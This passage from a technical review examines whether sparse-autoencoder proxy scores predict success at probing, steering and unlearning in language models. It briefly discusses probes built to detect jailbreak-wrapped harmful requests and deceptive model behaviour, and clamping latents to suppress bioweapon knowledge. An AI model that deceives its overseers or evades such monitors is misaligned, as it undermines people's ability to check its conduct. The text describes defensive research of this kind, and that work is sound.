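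Sparse probing does detect bigger differences. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The trained model's dictionaries scored only slightly higher on interpretability but much higher on single-latent probing. Part of that gap comes from the models rather than the dictionaries, since dense probes were also more accurate on the trained model (94%) than on the random one (84%).

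### Worse reconstruction and better probes

A more direct test is to change one step of training and see what happens to both the proxy and the probes. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, did this with whitening, an old technique that removes correlations from data. It rotates the activations so that their entries no longer vary together, then rescales each entry to the same variance:

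$$z = D^{-1/2} E^{\top} (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, the columns of $E$ are the directions along which activations vary independently, and $D$ holds the variance along each direction. The autoencoder works on $z$, and the program then reverses the transformation to reconstruct $x$.

Sarawatula and Klindt trained dictionaries in pairs, with and without whitening. Their settings cover two language models, two widths, three sparsity penalties for ReLU dictionaries and two L0 targets for TopK, which makes 20 pairs. The averages were:

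| Metric | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening lowered explained variance and improved probing in both architectures. The TopK comparison is cleaner because both members of a pair have the same L0 target. With ReLU, the same penalty may leave a different number of latents active when the data's scale changes. The differences in the last two rows are significant for ReLU but not for TopK.

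Whitening a TopK dictionary changes the marker, explained variance, by $\alpha = -0.044$ and the outcome, probing, by $\beta = 0.055$, in the notation that Buyse and Molenberghs use for drugs. Anyone who judged whitening by explained variance would have rejected it, much as microaneurysms would have counted against strict blood sugar control. But a single intervention is little evidence of what the next one will do.

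Explained variance can mislead in this way because it gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of all variance. If $w_1$ is that share, the unexplained variance splits into two parts:

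$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1 U_1 + (1 - w_1) U_{\text{rest}}$$

where $U_1$ is the unexplained fraction along the dominant direction and $U_{\text{rest}}$ the unexplained fraction of everything else. Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U_1$ is close to zero. In GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.97 and $U_{\text{rest}}$ about 0.14, which gives a total of $0.03 \times 0.14 \approx 0.004$ and an explained variance of 99.6%. Halving the error in everything else would raise the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

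The most extreme model was Qwen-2.5-7B, whose dictionaries explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A concept we want to probe for could easily be in the part the dictionaries missed. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, which may be one reason it helps.

### Eight architectures from 2023 to 2024

Designers of new architectures claim better reconstruction. If reconstruction is a good surrogate for usefulness, newer dictionaries should also make better probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of this. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, and deliberately included hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

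Each probe was judged by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random text with the property than to a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

The comparison of architectures used dictionaries with about 16,000 latents from SAEBench. The eight architectures date from October 2023 (the original ReLU) to December 2024 (Matryoshka). Each dictionary's score was the average AUC of 16-latent probes trained on every dataset, and the comparison kept only the best L0 for each architecture. Newer architectures did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the variation among architectures. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a summary for the forum LessWrong, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction may not be a great proxy for the tasks people care about.

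This analysis is the closest thing in the probing literature to a trial-level association in medicine. Each architecture corresponds to a drug, reconstruction to the marker, and probing to the outcome. But the analysis is weak because it relates probing to release date rather than to the reconstruction score, and the newest architecture, Matryoshka, reconstructs worse than several earlier ones. It also covers only eight architectures. As in the eye trial of interferon, a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. It does suggest that more than a year of work on reconstruction improved probing only slightly, if at all.

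Kantamneni and colleagues also compared Gemma Scope dictionaries for the larger Gemma-2-9B. Width made almost no difference to the probes, but a higher L0 improved them. This goes against the usual preference for sparse dictionaries and against choosing them by interpretability score, since Karvonen and colleagues found that latents are often easier to interpret at a low L0. One likely reason a higher L0 helps is that a dictionary with more active latents preserves more of the activation for the probe to use.

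Reconstruction quality predicted probing performance well when only the L0 changed. It barely predicted probing performance when the width changed, and whitening moved the two in opposite directions. In medicine, a marker like this would be acceptable only for comparing doses of the same drug.

### The quiver of arrows

Whether dictionary probes are worth using at all is a separate question. Kantamneni and colleagues answered it with a test they call the "quiver of arrows", which imitates a practitioner who can choose among several methods:

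1. They train five standard methods on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.
2. They pick the method with the best AUC on validation data, which they have held back from training, and record its AUC on a separate test set.
3. They add dictionary probes to the candidates and pick again, still by validation AUC.
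4. They subtract the first test AUC from the second. The difference is what the dictionary probes added.

Suppose the best standard method scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, and a dictionary probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner choosing by validation score would switch to the dictionary probe and lose 0.02 on the test data. If the experimenters had instead trained many dictionary probes and reported whichever did best on the test data, some would have looked good by luck.

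With plenty of balanced data, dictionary probes won the selection on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues expected that, so they also tried four harder conditions in which a restricted probe might have an edge:

- In the data scarcity condition, the number of training examples ranged from 2 to 1,024.
- For class imbalance, between 5% and 95% of the examples had the property.
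- To create label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- Under covariate shift, the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, some were in another language, and others had cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

The quiver only works if the validation data resemble the test data. With noisy labels or shifted texts they don't, so for those conditions the study compared a single dictionary probe directly with logistic regression. Dictionary probes gave no meaningful average improvement under data scarcity, class imbalance or label noise, and they did worse than logistic regression under covariate shift. A replication of the first three conditions on Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result.

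Kantamneni and colleagues accept that adding several dictionary probes at once makes it more likely that one will do well on the validation data by luck and then fail. But when they compared the best dictionary probe directly with the best standard method, the standard method also came out ahead.

The failure under covariate shift is the most surprising, because a latent for the right concept should have helped most there. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent, which an automated description linked to living rooms and parlours, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not fire on the translated phrase. Its description was accurate for English, so an interpretability score computed on mostly English text would not have revealed the problem.

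### Stronger baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain why a 2024 Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for dictionary probes in detecting questions about biological weapons. Their own probes used only the last token of a text, while Anthropic's used each latent's highest value over all tokens. When they tried Anthropic's method on 60 of their datasets, the share on which dictionary probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

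But the standard methods were still reading only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave them a probe that can also use the whole text:

$$\sum_t a_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and the learned vector $v$ determines what the probe detects at that token. With this baseline included, dictionary probes won on 8.7% of the datasets. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a method that used the whole text with one that didn't.

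Gallifant and colleagues (2025), however, found that dictionary probes beat baseline probes when the inputs were all the dictionary's latents, pooled over all tokens and reduced to on or off. Their baseline probes used only the last token. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that such results need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies used different latents, classifiers, baselines and pooling methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found that reducing latents to on or off made their probes worse.

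Latents were more successful at finding faults in datasets. One latent that fires on ungrammatical text often failed to match the labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and judged a quarter of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Another dataset was meant to test whether a probe can tell human writing from ChatGPT's. The best latent there fired mainly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts turned out to be more likely to end in a full stop.

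Ordinary probes could find both faults too. Logistic regression flagged many wrongly labelled sentences, and the ChatGPT probe also responded most to punctuation when run over millions of tokens of other text. Kantamneni and Engels still think dictionaries are more convenient for finding such faults, because public websites already list what each latent responds to. They also expect an ordinary probe to miss a fault that is only the second or third strongest signal in the data.

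### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a practical task. They wanted a probe that detects when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak (text meant to make the model ignore its safety training).

The probes were trained on harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another, then tested on different collections. Four jailbreaks were added to requests in the training data, and two others to requests in the test data. Both sets also included harmless prompts that look harmful. In the training data, these asked the model, for example, to count the words in a dangerous request. In the test data, they asked for the text in capitals or for synonyms. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 test examples with these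 differences. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data, and above 0.999 on the new kind of data. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A sparse probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on similar examples, but it did distinctly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the dense probe to do worse than the sparse one on unfamiliar requests, because they thought it would be more likely to learn accidental features of the training data.

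They suspected that the dictionaries had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

They also trained dense probes on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activation. For Gemma Scope, this lowered the AUC by 0.0018 on familiar validation data but by 0.048 on the new data. After the extra training on chat, the drop in AUC on the new data was still 0.039. The reconstruction had evidently lost information useful for probing, and testing only on familiar data would barely have shown it.

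When Smith and colleagues reset some latents before the extra training to let them learn chat concepts from scratch, the interpretability score could fall below that of the original dictionary, but probing still improved. They warn that the score depends heavily on which texts the experimenter uses, and that the reset latents had only a short time to train. Still, this is one of the few cases in which someone measured both interpretability and probing after the same change.

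The comparison is slightly unfair to dictionaries, as Smith and colleagues point out. One of the most predictive latents responded to question marks, which led them to realise that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences, which presumably helped the dense probe generalise. They think they might never have noticed the problem using dense probes alone, although the method Kantamneni and colleagues used for the ChatGPT dataset might have revealed it.

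Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, likewise found that linear probes beat dictionary probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. After these results and others on steering and unlearning, the DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. The team still recommends dictionaries for exploring unexplained behaviour in a model, but advises researchers to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given L0.

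### Would a perfect dictionary win?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks the DeepMind team tested the wrong thing. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts. He argues that this could be false even if the dictionary split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, so sparse probes might still not generalise better than dense ones.

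Smith and colleagues partly agree. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. A perfect dictionary would also have latents for misleading features of the training data, and a sparse probe could pick those just as easily. Still, one of the researchers replied to Marks that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the dictionaries hadn't found the right concepts. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's summary raised the possibility that a model represents different concepts most clearly at different layers. Reading a single layer for every task could therefore hurt sparse probes more than dense ones, which can combine many weak signals.

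Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person choose which latents a classifier may rely on, based on what the latents mean. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three of their covariate shift tasks. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC on two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost when the texts changed.

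Artificial data can settle part of the argument because the concept to detect is, by construction, one of the true features. A perfect dictionary would have a latent that fires exactly when that feature is present, so no probe could do better. On their SynthSAEBench data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured detection by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. The best dictionaries reached about 0.88, while ordinary logistic probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

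In this case at least, the dictionaries do worse than ordinary probes because they are imperfect, not because the concept is vague or foreign to the model. However, the ordinary probes were trained on well over a million labelled examples, and nobody has that many for a concept like harmful intent.

Matryoshka was again the best architecture in that test. But when Korznikov and colleagues trained four architectures on the same benchmark, Matryoshka had the lowest explained variance.

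## Do better proxy scores bring better steering?

A probe only reads a model's activations, but steering changes them. In a well-known demonstration from 2024, Anthropic researchers turned up a single latent, and Claude 3 Sonnet kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The usual method adds the latent's direction to the activation:

$$x_{\text{steer}} = x + \alpha \, m_f \, v_f$$

Here $v_f$ is the unit-length direction of latent $f$, and $m_f$ is the highest strength at which the latent fires on ordinary text. The experimenter chooses the steering factor $\alpha$. If the latent peaks at 40, a factor of 2 adds 80 times its direction. Steering has no visible effect when $\alpha$ is too small, and the model repeats one word endlessly when $\alpha$ is too large.

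One might expect that turning up an accurately described latent would make the model talk about the thing described. Researchers rely on this assumption when they use interpretability scores to choose a dictionary for steering.

### How AxBench scores a steered answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a test of steering that several later studies reuse. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from the automated descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope. For each concept, the model answers ten general instructions at 14 different steering factors. A language model acting as judge then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: whether it includes the concept ($C$), whether it responds to the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean, or zero if any of the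 three is zero:

$$\text{Steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Five of the instructions determine the best factor for the concept, and the other five provide the final score.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives real examples. With an alcohol latent turned up, Gemma-2-9B correctly translated "good evening" into French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave 2 points for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score, which is the harmonic mean, is $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. With a China latent turned up, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That earned 2 points for the concept, 1 for fluency and none for the instruction, so the score is 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.

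### Dictionaries against prompting and simple directions

Wu and colleagues compared latents with several other ways to steer, and also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to both detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
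| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the experimenter puts that instruction before the user's request. For difference in means, which is almost as simple, the experimenter averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and steers with the resulting vector.

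Prompting scored more than five times as high as the latents and did better on 94.5% of concepts. Difference in means scored 45% higher than the latents but did better on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. The probe's direction, another simple method, did worse than the latents.

Prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. Difference in means also needs labelled examples of each concept, which a dictionary doesn't. The test's main weakness is that the automated descriptions favour single words and miss more abstract concepts. If a description is wrong, the test scores the latent on how well it produces a concept it doesn't represent. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the dictionaries' poor result.

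The two rows for latents are more informative about the proxy metrics. Choosing the latent that best detects a concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Wang and colleagues trained 90 dictionaries, one for each combination of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five architectures (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated) and six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820. Each dictionary has about 16,000 latents. For each one, they averaged the interpretability and AxBench scores of 100 random latents. Scoring interpretability took 8 to 12 minutes per dictionary and scoring steering took 15 to 23 hours, so a reliable proxy would save a lot of time.

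To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every possible pair of dictionaries. A pair is concordant if the dictionary with the higher interpretability score also steers better, and discordant if it steers worse. Without ties, the correlation for $n$ dictionaries is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose four dictionaries, from least to most interpretable, have steering scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30. Interpretability and steering rank five of the six pairs in the same order and disagree only on the middle two dictionaries, so $\tau = (5 - 1)/6 = 0.67$. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Wang and colleagues used a version that also corrects for ties.

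Across all 90 dictionaries, $\tau$ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, the more interpretable dictionary was also better for steering, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

But this figure mixes dictionaries with very different L0 values. The correlation at each level of L0 is:

| L0 | Kendall's $\tau$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
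| About 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| About 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| About 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| About 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| About 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |
| Average | 0.165 | −0.03 to 0.36 |

At matched L0, the average correlation is just over half the pooled correlation, and its interval includes zero. The score seems useful for the sparsest dictionaries but not for the densest, though each row includes only 15 dictionaries.

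Sparsity probably accounts for much of the pooled correlation. Across all 90 dictionaries, those with higher explained variance had lower interpretability scores ($\tau = -0.41$) and steered worse ($\tau = -0.20$). A higher L0 would produce this pattern if it improves reconstruction but makes latents harder to describe and less useful for steering. The interpretability score would then partly duplicate the information in L0. Choosing the dictionary with higher explained variance would mean choosing the one that steers worse in about 60% of pairs.

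Even in the matched comparison, each row of the table mixes three language models, so some of the 0.54 could reflect differences between models. A practitioner who wants to steer Gemma-2-2B can only choose among dictionaries for that model. For Gemma-2-2B, with all L0 levels pooled, $\tau$ was 0.22 and its interval included zero. For Gemma-2-9B $\tau$ was 0.31, and for Qwen it was 0.46. Holding both the model and L0 fixed would leave five dictionaries in each group, too few to conclude much.

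Both scores also depend on the written description of the latent. A wrong description lowers the interpretability score and also the steering score, because the judge looks for the wrong concept. This could create a correlation unrelated to how well the dictionary steers. A vague description can push the two scores in opposite directions. One latent in the study was described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". Its interpretability score was only 0.57, but its steering score was 1.32, far above average. Almost any text contains words for actions, so the concept would have been easy to find in the steered answers.

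### Latents that detect and latents that cause

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation for the weak link between proxy scores and steering. They distinguish input latents, which respond to something in the text the model reads, from output latents, which affect the words it writes. An input latent can have a perfect interpretability score and still have little effect on what the model writes.

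To tell the two kinds apart, they first multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into words. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the latent seems to promote. The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly that also appear in this list. For the output score, they turn the latent up strongly while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and compute

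$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A score near 1 means that turning up the latent makes one of the listed tokens almost certain to come next.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model write "school school school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A latent in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with this one at the right strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

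Arad and colleagues measured 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Latents in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Few latents scored high on both.

Wang and colleagues' results for single latents fit this account. When they steered with only the most interpretable 10% of each dictionary's latents, the average steering score fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen. One latent for the symbol pi had a perfect interpretability score but a steering score of zero.

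Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove more generally that how a latent's activity varies with a model's behaviour on ordinary text doesn't always determine what an intervention on the latent will do. Suppose activations have two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every text we observe. If the output $F$ always equals $x_1$ in those texts, the rules $F = x_1$ and $F = x_1 - 5x_2$ fit the data equally well. But if we steer by adding $(0.6, 0.8)$ to the activations, the output rises by 0.6 under the first rule and falls by 3.4 under the second. No amount of the same kind of text can show which rule is right, just as data on untreated patients can't show what a drug does.

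Unlike a doctor, however, an experimenter can look inside the model and calculate how sensitive its output is to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues average this over many prompts:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the experimenter makes to it, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient, which gives the slope of the output in every direction.

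They tested such predictions on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by switching off single latents. Among latents that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of cases. A linear probe was right in only 17 to 35%, which is worse than chance, probably in part because it uses only the last token and predicts no change for latents that are inactive there. The gradient is most accurate for small changes, but useful steering often needs large ones.

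### Selecting latents that steer

If only some latents can steer, averaging over all of them may understate how well a dictionary can steer. Arad and colleagues therefore repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The scores for the other methods are from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
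| Latents, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with a high output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes dictionaries competitive with supervised methods. But much of the improvement came before selection, since their unselected latents already scored well above those in AxBench. They used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may have given higher scores. Within their experiment, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They didn't rerun the other methods with the new judge, so the comparison with LoRA and ReFT-r1 is uncertain. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the selected latents.

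The filter also removes concepts from the test, because each concept in AxBench belongs to one latent. The averages for the other methods still include the difficult concepts. CAST's run-in similarly admitted only patients who had responded to a drug. The remaining latents steer fairly well, but the latent for a concept someone needs may be among those removed.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that selection helps on their 90 dictionaries, and they proposed a different criterion, the change in token confidence. In the version they settled on, it compares the probability of the model's most likely next token before and after turning up a latent:

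$$\Delta C = \ln \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}}$$

If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, $\Delta C$ is −1.1. They kept latents with extreme values in either direction, regardless of their descriptions. The average steering score was 0.15 without selection, 0.26 with the output score and 0.34 with the new criterion.

Their abstract reports a 52.52% advantage over the output score, which is misleading because that figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over unselected latents. Directly comparing the two methods' scores on selected latents gives an advantage of about 30%.

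### Does the link vanish among the best latents?

Wang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that interpretability no longer predicts steering once the best latents have been selected. Their evidence for this changed between versions of the paper.

In an October 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues correlated interpretability with each dictionary's percentage gain from selection and found a $\tau$ of −0.069. This was a poor test because a high starting score limits the possible percentage gain. Suppose selection lifts one dictionary from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable dictionary steers better before and after selection, but it gains 100% while the other gains 200%. Interpretability would therefore correlate negatively with the gain even though it ranked the dictionaries correctly.

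The final version, published at ICLR 2026, fixes this by using the steering score after selection instead of the gain. The pooled $\tau$ is then 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. The correlation is still close to zero, so the objection about room for improvement no longer applies.

"Vanishes" still overstates this result. At matched L0, the average correlation fell from 0.165 before selection to 0.10 after it, a small change given the width of the intervals. At the two lowest levels of L0 it was still 0.25 and 0.29, though neither differs significantly from zero. The link was already weak among dictionaries of similar sparsity, and selection may have weakened it only a little further.

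Two features of the method could also hide a real link. First, even after latents are selected for steering, the interpretability score is still an average over 100 random latents. Testing whether the more interpretable of the selected latents steer better would require interpretability scores for those latents. Second, some of the selected sets contain only a few latents, and Wang and colleagues kept whichever of several sets steered best. The steering scores after selection therefore depend partly on luck, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

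### Does sparsity matter, and can better labels help?

If sparser dictionaries steer better, AxBench may have been unfair in another way, because the public descriptions it used belong to dictionaries with a fairly high L0. Jørgensen and Hansen tested dictionaries with an L0 of about 10 on Gemma-2-9B and found little difference from denser ones. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer, used to steer against jailbreaks. Neither L0 nor the unexplained share of variance reliably predicted how well a dictionary balanced safety against usefulness. Both studies cast doubt on L0 as a guide, although the pooled results from Wang and colleagues seem to favour sparser dictionaries.

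Better labels made more difference. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced automated descriptions with the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They looked for latents that fire on many tokens of posts with a given tag and on few tokens of other posts. After removing rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, the steering scores roughly equalled the LoRA score from AxBench. They were still lower than the score for prompting, although Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their subtitle that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

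Dropping the output score from this procedure made only a modest difference. Latents chosen only for matching a tag steered better than random ones, even when both kept their old automated descriptions. This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing latents for detection didn't help. This may be because Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best 50 matches among a huge number of latents and tags, whereas AxBench required a latent for every concept it tested. Their method also favours latents that stay active throughout a post, which may represent a topic instead of a single word.

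Detection seems to be a useful starting point for steering, but not enough by itself. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction for the same behaviour often steer about as well, so adding them may help when a dictionary has split one concept among several latents.

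A latent's layer also affects how well it steers. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering failed even at the strongest setting for 2.7% of latents at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 46% at layer 36. Arad and colleagues report that output latents are more common in later layers, but evidently many latents there are very hard to steer with.

A latent that produces the right concept may still disturb other parts of the model. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tests whether statistics that take little compute can predict when a latent's effect will change from one context to another and when steering with it will cause unwanted changes in other latents. Screening latents this way made steering cleaner on new text, but which of the two problems it reduced depended on the language model.

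## Do better proxy scores bring better unlearning?

A developer might use unlearning to remove a chatbot's knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous while keeping its ability to explain how vaccines work. Retraining the model without the unwanted texts would be the cleanest solution, but it costs too much, so researchers try to suppress the knowledge after training.

With a dictionary, the usual method has three steps:

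1. The experimenter collects a forget set of texts on the unwanted subject and a retain set of ordinary texts.
2. The program counts how often each latent fires on each set. It discards latents that fire on more than, say, 1% of the retain tokens, and keeps the 10 or 20 others that fire most often on the forget set.
3. Whenever one of these latents fires, the program clamps it, which means replacing its strength with a fixed negative value, $-c$.

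For a latent with strength $h_i$ and direction $d_i$, clamping changes the activation $x$ to

$$x' = x - (h_i + c)\, d_i$$

If the latent fires at 10 and $c$ is 20, this subtracts 30 times the latent's direction. It amounts to steering away from a concept, but only at tokens where the latent fires.

### The first comparison with fine-tuning

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of biological weapons from the chat versions of two small Google models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B. As a proxy for that knowledge, they used WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. A model can get a quarter of these right by guessing, so they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma-2B.

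In one case, they clamped a latent that fires on text about evolution and natural selection while Gemma-2B answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero changed nothing. Setting it to about −20 made the model give a wrong answer with more than 99% confidence and get 19 of the 24 orderings wrong. A model that had simply lost the knowledge would probably guess, so this looks more like misdirection than forgetting.

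Farrell and colleagues clamped 10 to 50 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model so that unwanted texts produce scrambled activations and other texts produce the usual ones. They measured side effects with questions on history, geography, computer science and ageing from MMLU, a general knowledge test. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping caused more errors on these questions than RMU, but it did less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. They concluded that either the dictionaries or the way of intervening would have to improve a lot.

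### The unlearning score in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues based SAEBench's unlearning test on this experiment. For each dictionary, the program tries 16 combinations of firing threshold, number of latents and clamping strength. It measures MMLU accuracy only on questions the model originally got right, and discards any combination that leaves it at 99% or below. The result is the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the remaining combinations. Suppose three combinations lower WMDP-bio accuracy to 70%, 55% and 30%, with MMLU accuracy at 99.7%, 99.2% and 96%. The result is 55%, because the third combination lowers MMLU accuracy too much.

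ReLU dictionaries have the worst reconstruction of the seven architectures, but Karvonen and colleagues report that they did about as well as the others on unlearning. Matryoshka dictionaries lead on five other metrics but not on this one. This may be because the test is lenient. Karvonen and colleagues point out that strongly steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if the dictionary has scattered the concept over many others. A dictionary can therefore score well without isolating dangerous biology.

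The layer matters much more than the dictionary's width. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, unlearning scores were near zero at the latest layer tested in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whether the dictionary had 16,000 latents or a million. Someone who chose one of the widest dictionaries at that layer for its high proxy scores would have found it nearly useless for unlearning.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge a serious limit to these results. A model can't unlearn what it doesn't know, and Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the available unlearning test sets. The 99% cutoff also makes the score sensitive to luck. With the 300 MMLU questions that Farrell and colleagues had for this model, three new errors would rule out a combination.

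No published study seems to have calculated a rank correlation between a proxy and unlearning, as Wang and colleagues did for steering. The SAEBench paper describes how architectures compare but doesn't report this correlation, although it could be calculated from the paper's public results. There is therefore very little evidence on whether proxy scores predict unlearning. A proxy is also less necessary here, because the unlearning test takes about 10 minutes per dictionary, hardly longer than the interpretability score takes.

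### Do wider dictionaries forget more selectively?

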